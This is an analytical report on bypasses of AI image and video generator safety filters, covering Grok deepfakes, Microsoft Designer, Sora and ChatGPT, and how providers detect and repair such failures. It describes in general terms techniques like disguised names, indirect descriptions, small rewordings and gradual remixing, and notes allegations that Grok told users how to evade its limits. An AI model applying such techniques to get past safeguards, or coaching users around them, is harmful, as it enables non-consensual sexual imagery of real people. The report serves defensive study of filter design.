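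To find out whether the fix is narrow, the tester also needs fresh wordings of the same class, ideally written before the fix and held back. The test should include some harmless requests too, to measure false blocks.

A tester of Grok would also have to keep the product, country and account type the same, because xAI's restrictions varied by all three. Running the test over the same days on a part of the product that the fix did not touch would help separate the fix's effects from those of other updates. The people judging the pictures should not know which round each picture came from.

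### The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon

Regulators acted without waiting for tests like these. California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop the creation and distribution of such images, and a week later 35 attorneys general made a similar demand, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). In March, Baltimore sued, claiming that xAI had broken consumer-protection law by promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026).

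Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they are the first US states to sue over these images. The defendants include SpaceX, X and xAI, now owned by SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Both states rely on consumer-protection law, so they accuse the companies of deceiving the public as well as making a dangerous product. Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, and says "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Virginia also calls X's January statements about the new restrictions false or misleading, because people could still make the images through the app and website. The suits allege that Grok can still produce them and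 tells users how to get around its limits.

The company, SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it also acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police. This reply suggests that the filters worked and a few determined people got past them. That is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that plain requests were enough, at least for December and early January.

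The company's account is better supported for the months after that, because there were restrictions to break. But Virginia alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around them and that Musk's companies failed to deal with the prompts quickly. To prove this, the state would need to show when the companies learned of each prompt and how long it kept working.

The suits add little independent evidence so far, because both draw heavily on news investigations and repeat CCDH's estimate. In early December 2026 they were less than two weeks old, and no court had tested the allegations. The states want court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of any profits from them, and civil penalties. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number to be proved at trial. If the court counts each picture as a violation, the states will need better figures than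 outsiders can supply. xAI's own logs would be the obvious source, and they should also contain the refusals.

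## From discovery to repair in Microsoft Designer, Sora and ChatGPT

Outsiders can use letters, company statements and press reports to estimate when the providers of three products besides Grok learned of a bypass and how long they took to act. The record is most complete for Microsoft, whose image tools had caused problems for months before sexual pictures of Taylor Swift made them notorious.

### Microsoft's early warnings

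In October 2023, Microsoft's free Bing Image Creator began using DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's newest image model. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reported on 6 October that 4chan users were making antisemitic propaganda with it.

Josh McDuffie, a Canadian in an online community that makes AI pictures, found a way to get gory pictures of politicians, celebrities and members of minorities. His bypass replaced something forbidden with something harmless that looks like it, as some of the Adversarial Nibbler volunteers had done. He decided his experiment had gone too far and tried to report it. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), a column by Geoffrey Fowler, describes what happened next.

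Microsoft (2023) had just announced rewards of up to $15,000 for people who found flaws in its AI-powered Bing products, including Bing Image Creator. McDuffie sent in his prompt, and Microsoft rejected it two days later, saying it did not meet the company's requirements for a security vulnerability. He described the problem differently and got a second rejection. Fowler submitted the prompt himself and received the same email. He also filled in Bing's form for reporting problematic pictures, waited a week and heard nothing.

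Fowler then called Microsoft's chief communications officer. On 27 November, the company conceded that it could have done more. On 5 December, it wrote that it had improved its safeguards and that they "will catch similar types of prompts moving forward". When Fowler tried again later that month, the original prompt no longer worked, but with a few words changed, the tool still drew people with injured necks and faces, though with less blood.

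The problem lay more in Microsoft's filters than in the image model. OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked McDuffie's prompt, and all but one of about six competing products also refused it.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, believed he had found a way past DALL-E 3's filters, and on 1 December 2023 he reported it to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. In a reply the same day, which GeekWire published, the staff who ran the system said they looked for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts and saw none in his report. They advised him to contact OpenAI and closed the case. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no response, so he posted an open letter on LinkedIn five days later. He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal.

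Both companies later said they had investigated Jones's technique and found that it did not get past their filters. His letters do not describe the technique, so outsiders can't tell who was right. But Microsoft closed the case quickly, which suggests that nobody had tested his claim by then. Like the bounty staff, the people handling his report were looking for conventional security flaws and did not count a forbidden picture as one.

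### The Taylor Swift pictures

On 6 January 2024, a sexual AI picture of Taylor Swift appeared in a 4chan thread that challenged members to get past the filters of several image generators, including Microsoft's. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) takes this date from Graphika, a research firm that studies disinformation. According to Graphika, the pictures reached Telegram on 17 January and X on 18 January. One post on X drew more than 47 million views before its removal.

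404 Media reported on 25 January that the pictures had come from 4chan and a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, another free tool built on DALL-E 3. Microsoft replied the next day that it was investigating, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) reported on 29 January that Microsoft had strengthened Designer's check on prompts.

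The change came four days after the press report and 23 days after the first picture. The longer gap shows that a bypass can circulate for weeks before an outsider reports it. It doesn't measure Microsoft's reaction time, because the company may not have known about the thread.

According to VentureBeat, which relied on 404 Media's reporting, the repair stopped users from getting past the filter by slightly disguising a celebrity's name or by describing a sexual scene without sexual terms. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user complaining that several celebrities now came out as "generic girls". Complaints like this are decent evidence that the repair worked at first, since the people making them wanted it to fail, but they aren't evidence of whether it still worked a month later.

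It is less certain that Designer produced the Swift pictures. Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters "out of extreme caution" while it investigated. OpenAI denied that the pictures were made with ChatGPT or its API, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. SiliconANGLE objected at the time that 404 Media was the only source for the Telegram link, and said it could find nobody on 4chan claiming responsibility. About a week later, Graphika's study gave better evidence that the pictures originated on 4chan, but a thread that names several generators doesn't show which one made a given picture.

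Some critics thought the repair protected only celebrities. Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, argued that it might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. A generator that works only from text can't draw a stranger's face from a name, so the people most exposed are those whose faces were common in its training data. A product that accepts uploaded photographs exposes everyone, and blocking a list of famous names doesn't protect people who aren't on it.

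The repair also did not help with other companies' products. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had produced explicit clips of Swift from an otherwise innocuous prompt.

### Two days in March

Jones had meanwhile continued testing Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that also used DALL-E 3. He found that even without a bypass, harmless prompts for everyday scenes sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) told Microsoft's board how the company had handled his reports. Messages to its Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, and the sender got no tracking number or indication of when to expect an answer. A senior leader on the product told him the office did not forward such reports to the product's team.

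He sent that letter on 6 March 2024, along with one to the FTC, and the press covered both immediately. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

Jones had been pressing Microsoft for three months. Two days after his letters, Copilot Designer blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, including phrases from the abortion debate and a slang term for cannabis. It also blocked requests for images of teenagers playing with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. But The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that the tool still generated images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

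Blocking a phrase is quick, which may explain the two days. But someone who wants an ordinary campaign placard for either side of the abortion debate is now wrongly blocked, while different wording may still produce a disturbing picture on the same subject.

### Sora: changing the rule, then the filter

OpenAI opened its Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users could post clips to a shared feed and remix one another's, and well-known cartoon and game characters soon filled the feed. Many of those clips involved no bypass, because the filter was not set to block the characters. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was telling studios their characters could appear unless the owners opted out.

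On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a blog post that the rule would change to give rights holders finer control over their characters, closer to the opt-in arrangement that Sora already used for people's faces. He warned that some clips would still get through and that the filters would need several rounds of work. Users who wanted a forbidden character now had a reason to reword their prompts. When 404 Media tested the app after the change, it could still generate Nintendo characters and real people's likenesses with methods that had worked on earlier generators.

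Problems with clips of real people also required changes to both rules and filters. OpenAI required consent from living people but allowed historical figures, so it needed a new rule to stop users from making demeaning clips of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused all clips of him, and OpenAI said that representatives of other dead public figures could ask it to exclude them. Four days later, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and his union, SAG-AFTRA. Sora had reproduced Cranston's voice and face without his consent. This already broke the rules, so OpenAI needed a better filter, and it said it had strengthened its safeguards.

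Remixing makes a late rule change harder to enforce, because once a character appears in one clip, other users can build on that clip without describing the character. The number of offending clips that were remixes is unknown.

OpenAI learned of these problems within three weeks of the launch, when people represented by lawyers, unions or estates raised them publicly. Letting people request exclusion doesn't protect anyone whose relatives don't know they can ask or have no formal standing to do so. Outsiders can no longer test how well the later filters worked, because OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

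### ChatGPT and the altered joke

Mindgard, the British security company, reported one flaw in ChatGPT's picture filters before it found the better-known one. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to get sexualised pictures of invented and real people. Mindgard found the flaw on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made with a different approach.

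By then, the company had found that a slight change to a widely shared humorous prompt led ChatGPT to add graphic violence and sexual content that nobody had asked for. The company told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers, who believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, easily got around the block.

OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it. In the BBC's story, republished as Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers still got disturbing pictures after further small changes. Capital FM's article of the same title dates the story to 18 June, so OpenAI made the announced change within seven weeks of Mindgard's report, and possibly in less than three.

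An automated reply is weak evidence that nobody acted. If Mindgard is right about the early block, someone at OpenAI was working on the problem before any journalist called. That person may have read the report or may have noticed the joke spreading, since OpenAI said it had been "investigating this trend". Either way, Mindgard had no one to tell that the block didn't work.

Because the prompt looked innocent, the check on the finished picture should have been the main defence, but it failed too. In its statement to the BBC, OpenAI did not explain why the pictures got through. Filtering may be difficult partly because OpenAI's guidance on ChatGPT's behaviour permits extreme gore and sexual material in artistic, historical, scientific and news contexts. A filter that follows this guidance has to assess a picture's purpose as well as detect gore.

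The BBC understood that OpenAI was also adding measures to discourage the model from drawing anything in response to the prompt. That would stop this joke prompt and perhaps similar ones. Better detection of gore in finished images would also stop the same image when it came from an unrelated prompt. OpenAI changed its filters again for Images 2.5 in September, but nobody outside the company can say whether Mindgard's report contributed.

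### Repeated refusals from Grok

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same prompt worked on Grok and supplied a video of it working the previous weekend. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused every time. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If the prompt works one time in ten, someone who tries it 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing only refusals. Axios did not publish how many attempts it made. Grok's provider might also have changed the filter after that weekend and before Axios tested it, but the company did not respond to Axios's questions.

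Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results. The BBC saw how the researchers prompted ChatGPT and looked at some of the pictures, which is good evidence that ChatGPT had the flaw. Neither news organisation published a success rate, so a single success and a series of refusals can't show whether Grok was more resistant than ChatGPT.

### What got the providers to act

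The table lists the main episodes. Times run from the first known report to the provider's announced change, but start at 404 Media's story for Designer and at the app's launch for Sora.

| Product | Who raised the problem | What immediately preceded the change | Time | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator, 2023 | A user, then a journalist | A call to the head of communications | About seven weeks | The same prompt with a few words changed |
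| Designer, January 2024 | 404 Media | Press coverage and public outrage | Four days | Unknown |
| Copilot Designer, March 2024 | An employee | Letters to the FTC and the board, with press coverage | About three months | Crash scenes and Disney characters |
| Sora, characters | Studios and the public | Public complaints | Three days | Reworded requests |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Mindgard | A BBC enquiry | At most seven weeks | The same prompt with further small changes |

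Providers acted fastest when the forbidden pictures were already public. A provider doesn't need to reproduce a bypass to know it has a problem when millions of people are looking at the result. Providers took weeks or months to act on reports from a lone user, an employee and a security company, although each report gave more detail about the cause than a viral picture does.

The Bing case gives the clearest evidence that the reporting channel affects whether a provider acts. McDuffie and Fowler sent Microsoft the same prompt through the bounty programme and received three rejections between them. Microsoft acted on the same information after Fowler called an executive in charge of communications. Such an executive can get a safety team's attention quickly and has a reason to, whereas the bounty staff were applying a definition that excluded harmful pictures.

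The effect of press attention is harder to isolate in the other cases. Within days, the Swift pictures drew responses from the White House, the actors' union and a huge number of angry fans, any of which might have been enough to prompt a repair. Jones sent his letters to a regulator as well as to journalists. OpenAI had probably begun blocking the ChatGPT prompt before the BBC called, so the enquiry may have sped up and widened a repair already under way.

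Relying on journalists has drawbacks even when it works. Journalists can take up only a few cases, and they prefer those with famous victims or shocking pictures. Their coverage also reveals that a bypass exists. The Post and the BBC withheld the exact prompts, but a general description can still encourage readers to look for a bypass.

### How far the repairs reached

Almost every repair here was narrower than the problem. Microsoft's filter stopped McDuffie's original prompt but not close variants, even though the company had promised to catch similar prompts. OpenAI's successive changes to ChatGPT had the same weakness. In both cases, testers got past the filters with only small alterations, which suggests that the filters recognized the wording of the prompts better than the content they were meant to block.

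The repair to Designer was broader because it dealt with disguised names and indirect descriptions for a range of celebrities, but it still covered only certain kinds of prompt. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said that the 4chan users saw each new restriction as another obstacle to "defeat", so they would probably look for kinds it didn't cover.

The broadest repairs removed a capability. In February 2024, after users complained that Gemini was drawing people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms, Google stopped it from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. Users did not need to reword prompts to trigger this error, and few rewordings would get around a ban on drawing people. The ban also blocked harmless portraits. OpenAI's pause on clips of King was a narrower measure of the same kind, and it blocked respectful clips along with demeaning ones.

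Providers under pressure therefore have two quick options. They can block a known wording, which leaves most of the weakness in place, or block a whole subject, which stops a lot of legitimate work. A fix that stops the forbidden pictures and spares the rest usually requires retraining or redesigning a filter, which takes longer than press coverage lasts. A narrow fix can be a sensible first step while that work continues, but it becomes a problem when a provider announces it as the solution and outsiders cannot find out whether anything followed.

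Outside retests by Fowler and Mindgard showed that some variants still worked after the repair, but they didn't publish how many they tried. Readers therefore can't tell from the published accounts whether the fix was poor, with one variant in three still working, or blocked most variants, with only one in 300 working.

### Repairs that leave no story

These cases reached the public because something went wrong. Suppose a provider receives 100 reports of bypasses, repairs 90 within a week and overlooks the other ten. The people who reported the 90 have no reason to call a journalist, but five of the other ten people call one. The press then publishes five stories about a provider that ignored a warning until a reporter intervened. It would publish the same five stories if the provider had received only ten reports and overlooked them all, so the coverage doesn't show what share of reports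 a provider overlooks.

The cases can therefore show that a reporting channel failed, and sometimes how, but not how often. Microsoft's rejection emails are good evidence that its bounty rules excluded harmful pictures in October 2023, but they don't show how many other reports its staff handled well, or whether OpenAI's record was better or worse.

Selective reporting also distorts the picture of repairs. A journalist who retests a bypass has much more to write about if some variant still works than if they all fail, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise the ones that work. Narrow fixes probably make up a smaller share of repairs than the published cases suggest.

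Some of the missing cases could make the providers look worse. Bypasses that private groups keep to themselves also go unreported, and they may last longer than any delay in the table. An ordinary person shown in the resulting pictures is also much less likely than Taylor Swift to get a provider to change its filter within four days.

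## How providers detect bypasses and close the gaps

In most of the cases above, someone outside the company told the provider that its filter had failed. Providers also look for failures themselves. They have published enough to show how they do this, but they seldom say how often it succeeds.

### Finding what the filters missed

Checking a random sample of pictures finds false blocks much more easily than bypasses. If staff check 1,000 blocked pictures and decide that 600 broke no rule, they know the share of wrong blocks to within about three percentage points. Missed violations are scattered among the far larger number of pictures that passed. If one in a million of those is a missed violation, someone who checks 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Providers therefore need signals to help them choose which pictures to check.

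User reports are the simplest signal. According to Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, the image generator Firefly has one control for reporting harmful or biased pictures and another for rating their quality. When Firefly blocks a prompt, the notice includes a "Flag for review" button for reporting false blocks. Adobe warns that people report less if they can't easily find the button. Under Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, users can report any picture to the moderators. Reports work best for pictures that appear in public or that the user didn't want.

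OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) described a "report + takedown" system for its video app, in which staff checked reports and could remove clips. Removing a clip protects viewers, but the prompt behind it can keep working until someone changes a filter.

Live monitoring tracks filter results as they come in. A sudden rise in blocks on one subject suggests that people are trying something new, and some of them may be succeeding. A slower second check can find the successes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads the content policy and reasons about whether something breaks it. OpenAI sometimes lets this model finish its check after the user has received a response, which keeps the product fast and still allows the company to intervene. When the slow check rejects something that a fast one passed, the provider has probably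 found a missed violation without waiting for a complaint.

Overall totals can hide a new bypass. If a filter lets through 10 prohibited images one week and 500 the next, the increase barely changes a total that includes millions of ordinary images. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of text moderation, therefore proposes adding monitors for the kinds of content most likely to cause harm, then making small updates aimed at those examples.

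Reviewing stored conversations later helps most with remixing, because a reviewer who reads all the edits together can see where they were heading. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 card that it has expanded monitoring during and after generation, but it gives few details except on biological misuse.

Accounts that keep trying after refusals are another signal. Microsoft has published an unusually full description of how it uses this signal in Azure OpenAI, a service through which businesses build products on OpenAI's models. The description does not cover Microsoft's own Designer. Microsoft scores each business on how often its traffic contains harmful content, how severe the content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards raise the score. *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a dashboard that shows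 a business which of its own users keep triggering blocks, if the business sends Microsoft information that tells those users apart.

A series of refusals is most informative when it ends in a success. If a user submits four similar requests and only the last one passes, staff can compare it with the other three to find out why the filter treated them differently. The user may have found a bypass or revised a legitimate request that was wrongly blocked.

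Providers also monitor what people post publicly. Adobe (2024) lists "social media watch" and red teaming among its methods. After people complained on social media that Firefly often failed to produce pictures for the term "drag queen", Adobe wrote test prompts about gender identity and used them to train the model. That complaint concerned a harmless request, but providers can respond the same way to bypasses that people share publicly.

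Software can search for requests unlike anything the filter has seen. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a filter for text chatbots. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar conversations in the filter's training data, and averages the distances to them:

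novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

The system flags any conversation more novel than 99% of the training examples. About 1% of familiar material would also exceed this limit, so a million ordinary conversations could produce about 10,000 flags. The system therefore groups similar flags and shows staff only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask for, or noise.

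A bypass that a few people keep to themselves may never form a group that large. The method is also designed to find new subjects, so it is less suited to finding disguised versions of familiar requests. Sangfor's staff collect these from customers, their own red teaming, research papers and security forums.

### From a report to a repair

A user might report that a generator drew a clown when asked for a man with a white-painted face, a red ball for a nose and enormous shoes. Staff first try to reproduce the failure with the same product version, uploads and earlier messages. A prompt that works only one time in 50 may take well over 100 attempts to reproduce.

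They can save most of that effort if the provider has kept the original picture, by running it through the output check and reading the score. If the picture scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5, a small adjustment might be enough. If it scored 0.03, the classifier doesn't recognise this kind of clown at all.

Next, staff look for other failures with the same cause. Three reports of clowns may need three different repairs. One user described a clown without naming it, which the prompt check should have caught. Another asked for a circus portrait, and nothing in the prompt indicated a clown. A third remixed a photograph in small steps. Sorting the reports by what the pictures show would put all three together, and sorting them by wording would scatter the described clowns over dozens of groups, so staff have to establish which check failed and why.

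The cause of a bypass determines which layer the provider needs to change. The described clown calls for a change to the prompt check, the circus portrait to the output check, and the remixed photograph to the joint check of picture and edit. Sometimes the filter correctly enforces a rule that is itself the problem, as when Sora allowed cartoon characters whose owners objected.

Before releasing the change, staff can run the same kind of before-and-after test that would suit Grok, with fresh wordings and harmless requests. They can also include old bypasses that earlier repairs closed, in case the change reopens them. *RvB* (2026) describes an automated version of this cycle for text chatbots. One AI agent attacks the filter, a second writes rules against the attacks that worked, and a set of harmless queries tests whether the new rules block too much. Over successive rounds, the filter stopped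 a growing share of attacks, and successful attacks took more turns.

Before deploying a changed filter, a provider can run it silently alongside the old one and examine the cases where their results differ. It can also release a strict version and relax it later. OpenAI often starts a new product with stricter policies and more computing power for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product. Adobe calls its version of this approach "safeguard then scale".

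### Why blocking the phrase fails

The fastest repair is to add the reported phrase to a blocklist. Microsoft explains in its documentation for Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service for businesses, that a blocklist matches only exact text and can't match pictures. If there are ten common ways to describe each of three features, the face, the nose and the shoes, they can be combined into 1,000 prompts. Blocking one phrase for the nose stops only 100 of them. Blocking all ten stops every prompt that describes the nose in one of those ways, but the user can describe the wig instead.

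Blocklists work better when the word itself is offensive. Adobe found them "extremely successful" at suppressing hateful and derogatory language, but it warns against blocking every word that could be violent, such as "zombie" or "attack". Firefly sometimes deletes a forbidden word and draws the rest, so a request for a named celebrity dancing produces an unnamed woman dancing. This blocks fewer harmless requests than refusing the whole prompt. It would do little against a prompt that describes the clown, because he is still recognisable if the nose is left out.

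*Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines*, a 2023 thread on Adobe's forum, shows how blocklists could go wrong in Firefly's first months. One user reported that Firefly refused to draw lesbians on a date but accepted the same scene with "two women". If the word was the cause, the block was insulting to the user and did not prevent the picture. Adobe staff agreed that "handicapped" should not have been on the list, and the correction took about a week to reach users. They had removed "ominous" from the list a few weeks before one complaint, but the live product was still blocking it.

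### Training a broader filter from a few examples

A general fix stops a whole class of requests, including wordings nobody has tried yet. Training a filter to do this takes many examples, but a provider usually starts with only a few. For text chatbots, *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed generating many variations of each known bypass and training the filter on them. This substantially reduced the success of both known and unfamiliar kinds of bypass, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

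In the clown example, a language model would replace the nose with a wig, move the man from a circus to a birthday party, and translate the prompt into other languages. A filter trained only on these variations might block any prompt that mentions face paint. The training data should therefore also include harmless prompts that look similar, such as a football fan with a painted face, a mime, or a toddler in her father's shoes. Each shares some features with the forbidden prompts, so the filter has to learn which combinations of features indicate a clown.

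Ming and colleagues start with at least 30 examples of each new problem. Three language models turn these into about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. If the problem is a new subject, all the harmless samples concern that subject. If it is a new style of disguise, the system also applies that style to harmless requests so the filter doesn't learn to block the style itself.

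The system then runs the current filter on the new samples and shifts the training set towards those it misclassifies. A filter that has not been trained on descriptions of clowns will probably pass nearly all of them, so most of its errors will be missed violations. A different filter might block everything about circuses and need more harmless examples instead. When the researchers reversed the adjustment, the updated filter performed worse.

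An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems without staff taking over. The filter handles only text, and some of the researchers work for Sangfor. Faster updates also help only after staff accept that there is a problem, which was the slow step when outsiders reported bypasses to Microsoft and OpenAI.

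Microsoft offers businesses a standard and a rapid method for adding a category of forbidden content. The standard method covers only text, needs at least 50 examples, and can take several hours to train. The rapid method, which Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* describes for urgent incidents, covers both text and pictures and needs only a few examples. It searches for content similar to the examples, so it should catch pictures that closely resemble a reported one but may miss the same subject drawn in a very different style.

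OpenAI discloses much less about how it learns from reports. Its September card mentions "new training to address the feedback we've collected", but OpenAI had used the same words in April, so readers can't tell what it has changed since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) says the company refines its automated tests to reduce false positives and false negatives, but doesn't explain what happens to a user's report.

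### Comparing the repairs

The table compares the main repairs. Providers usually combine several of them.

| Repair | What it stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked term | The exact words | Synonyms and descriptions | False blocks in unrelated requests |
| Retrained text classifier | A class of wordings | Prompts that look harmless | Examples, training time and possible new errors |
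| Joint analysis of prompt and upload | Harmless parts that combine into a forbidden edit | Edits spread over separate conversations | An extra check on every edit |
| Reasoning model that judges intent | Unfamiliar wordings with a recognisable purpose | Requests that conceal their purpose | Computing power and delay |
| Stricter output check | Visible violations, however the user asked | Violations that depend on consent or context | False blocks across the product |
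| Retrained generator | Pictures the model would otherwise draw | Requests unlike the training examples | Time and possible loss of picture quality |
| Suspended account | One account's further attempts | The same bypass from any other account | Harm to users suspended by mistake |

Analyzing the picture and prompt together matters most when the same picture can lead to very different results. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is a test set for generators that turn a still picture and a prompt into a video. One of its starting pictures shows hands beside a knife, which can lead to a cooking scene or to self-harm depending on the prompt. Separate filters for text and pictures did well in several categories. The text filter was stronger because harmful prompts in those categories often described the harmful content directly, but rewording the prompts removes that advantage.

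A reasoning model can apply a new rule without thousands of examples because it takes the written rule as input. A conventional classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so a provider has to retrain it when the policy changes. With a reasoning model, staff could add a sentence stating that face paint with a red nose counts as a clown, whatever the prompt calls it. OpenAI says it can update policies in its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, faster than it could retrain a classifier. It has used the model for image generation and Sora 2.

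The main drawback of safety reasoning is that it takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of its reasoning model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents an alternative from Google that needs less computing power, a dedicated image classifier built on a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

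Many image filters work poorly when the rules change. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures. An image editor made the safe picture in each pair by changing only the offending part of the unsafe one, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the pictures under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one under which 59% of the pictures were unsafe. Filters trained on a single policy did much worse on the others.

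To fix this, the researchers first trained a model to describe unsafe content in about 100,000 pictures. They then gave it pictures with written policies and rewarded it for correct verdicts. On a separate test covering nine kinds of harm, the model scored 72.2 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for ShieldGemma 2 and 43.6 for a conventionally trained filter. The extra pictures may account for part of the gain over the conventional filter. The model scored 89.0 for sexual content but only 50.6 for hate. Adding the policy training raised the overall score from 67.0 to 72.2 but lowered the score for illegal activity from 72.9 to 62.0, a drop that a provider would have missed by looking only at the overall score.

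A stricter output check is the main defence when the prompt doesn't reveal the harm. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested a text filter on requests that never named their harm, using a set fixed before any video was generated so that the results couldn't influence the selection. The filter blocked only 24% of them, but 64% when the same requests opened with a harmless scene, which suggests that it was reacting to the form of a request as well as its content. The study also tested three checks on the video itself. One used a moderation model on 16 frames a second, another used a video model on every segment, and the third called the video model only when a separate guard raised an alarm. The third saves computing power, but the video model never checks anything that doesn't trigger the guard.

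Retraining the generator can make it less likely to produce unsafe images, but it can also spoil harmless ones. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) tests an alternative for generators that assemble pictures from a stored set of visual building blocks, called a codebook. The researchers changed the codebook to remove nudity, using 100 pairs of examples in the first round and 100 more in each later round. For some prompts, several rounds removed nudity that a single round had not. Changing the model's learned values instead made its pictures significantly worse.

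*PromptGuard* (2025) adds a learned signal to each prompt to steer the model towards safe pictures, without changing the model itself. To cover a new category, the researchers train the signal on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, plus harmless data. On one set of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, 5.5% of the pictures were unsafe, compared with 24.1% for a conventional safety filter. These results come from a research model and don't show how the method would perform in a commercial product with millions of users trying new wordings.

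A provider can withhold a feature if no filter is good enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's video model can change what people say in an existing clip, but that Google is restricting this until it better understands how to offer it safely. Users can't get access to a withheld feature by rewording their prompts, but honest users, such as someone correcting a slip in their own speech, have to go without it too.

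Suspension is the only repair in the table that deals with the user instead of the request. Midjourney may warn users, give them a time-out or ban them, and it threatens suspension without a refund for anyone who tries to use the image editor to break its rules. Microsoft usually emails an Azure customer and allows it to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. The Azure customer is a business, so suspending it could also cut off everyone who uses its product.

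### What monitoring costs in privacy

To detect bypasses after they happen, providers have to examine what people write, upload and make. Adobe tells users that software and people may review their prompts, uploads and results. Midjourney applies its rules to private, hidden and deleted pictures as well as public ones. Users lose privacy, and so may friends or relatives who appear in uploaded photographs and never agreed to any review.

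Microsoft stores prompts and outputs from its Azure OpenAI service for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer (Singh, 2025). Software normally reviews the flagged material. Authorised employees may see it if the software is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, and a manager has to approve their access. Customers with sensitive data can apply to opt out of storage and human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

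Microsoft also says it doesn't use Azure customers' prompts to improve its filters without consent. That protects confidential work, but it may prevent Microsoft from training on the clearest example of a new bypass. Once staff understand the class of bypass, they can partly solve this by writing their own example and having a language model vary it, without copying anything from a customer.

Some checks need less access to users' files. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists hash-matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It can identify a known picture without anyone looking at the user's other files, but it can't identify a newly generated one because its fingerprint hasn't been recorded.

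Providers can also keep only flagged conversations, delete them after a short time and separate them from users' names. These limits are reasonable for most traffic, but they make remixing harder to detect. A user who spreads small edits over several weeks may not trigger a flag until the provider has deleted the early steps. To catch such users, a provider has to keep more harmless conversations for longer, and it should be able to show that this finds enough abuse to justify the intrusion.

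### Keeping a repair from blocking too much

Users of Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image models, have complained that its safety filter became too strict. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that the filter had begun to block entire categories of clothing, forcing businesses back to expensive photo shoots. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, another user made a similar complaint about sleepwear and guessed that a safety update was responsible. The guess is plausible, because ordinary pictures of sleepwear resemble the sexual pictures that the filter has to block.

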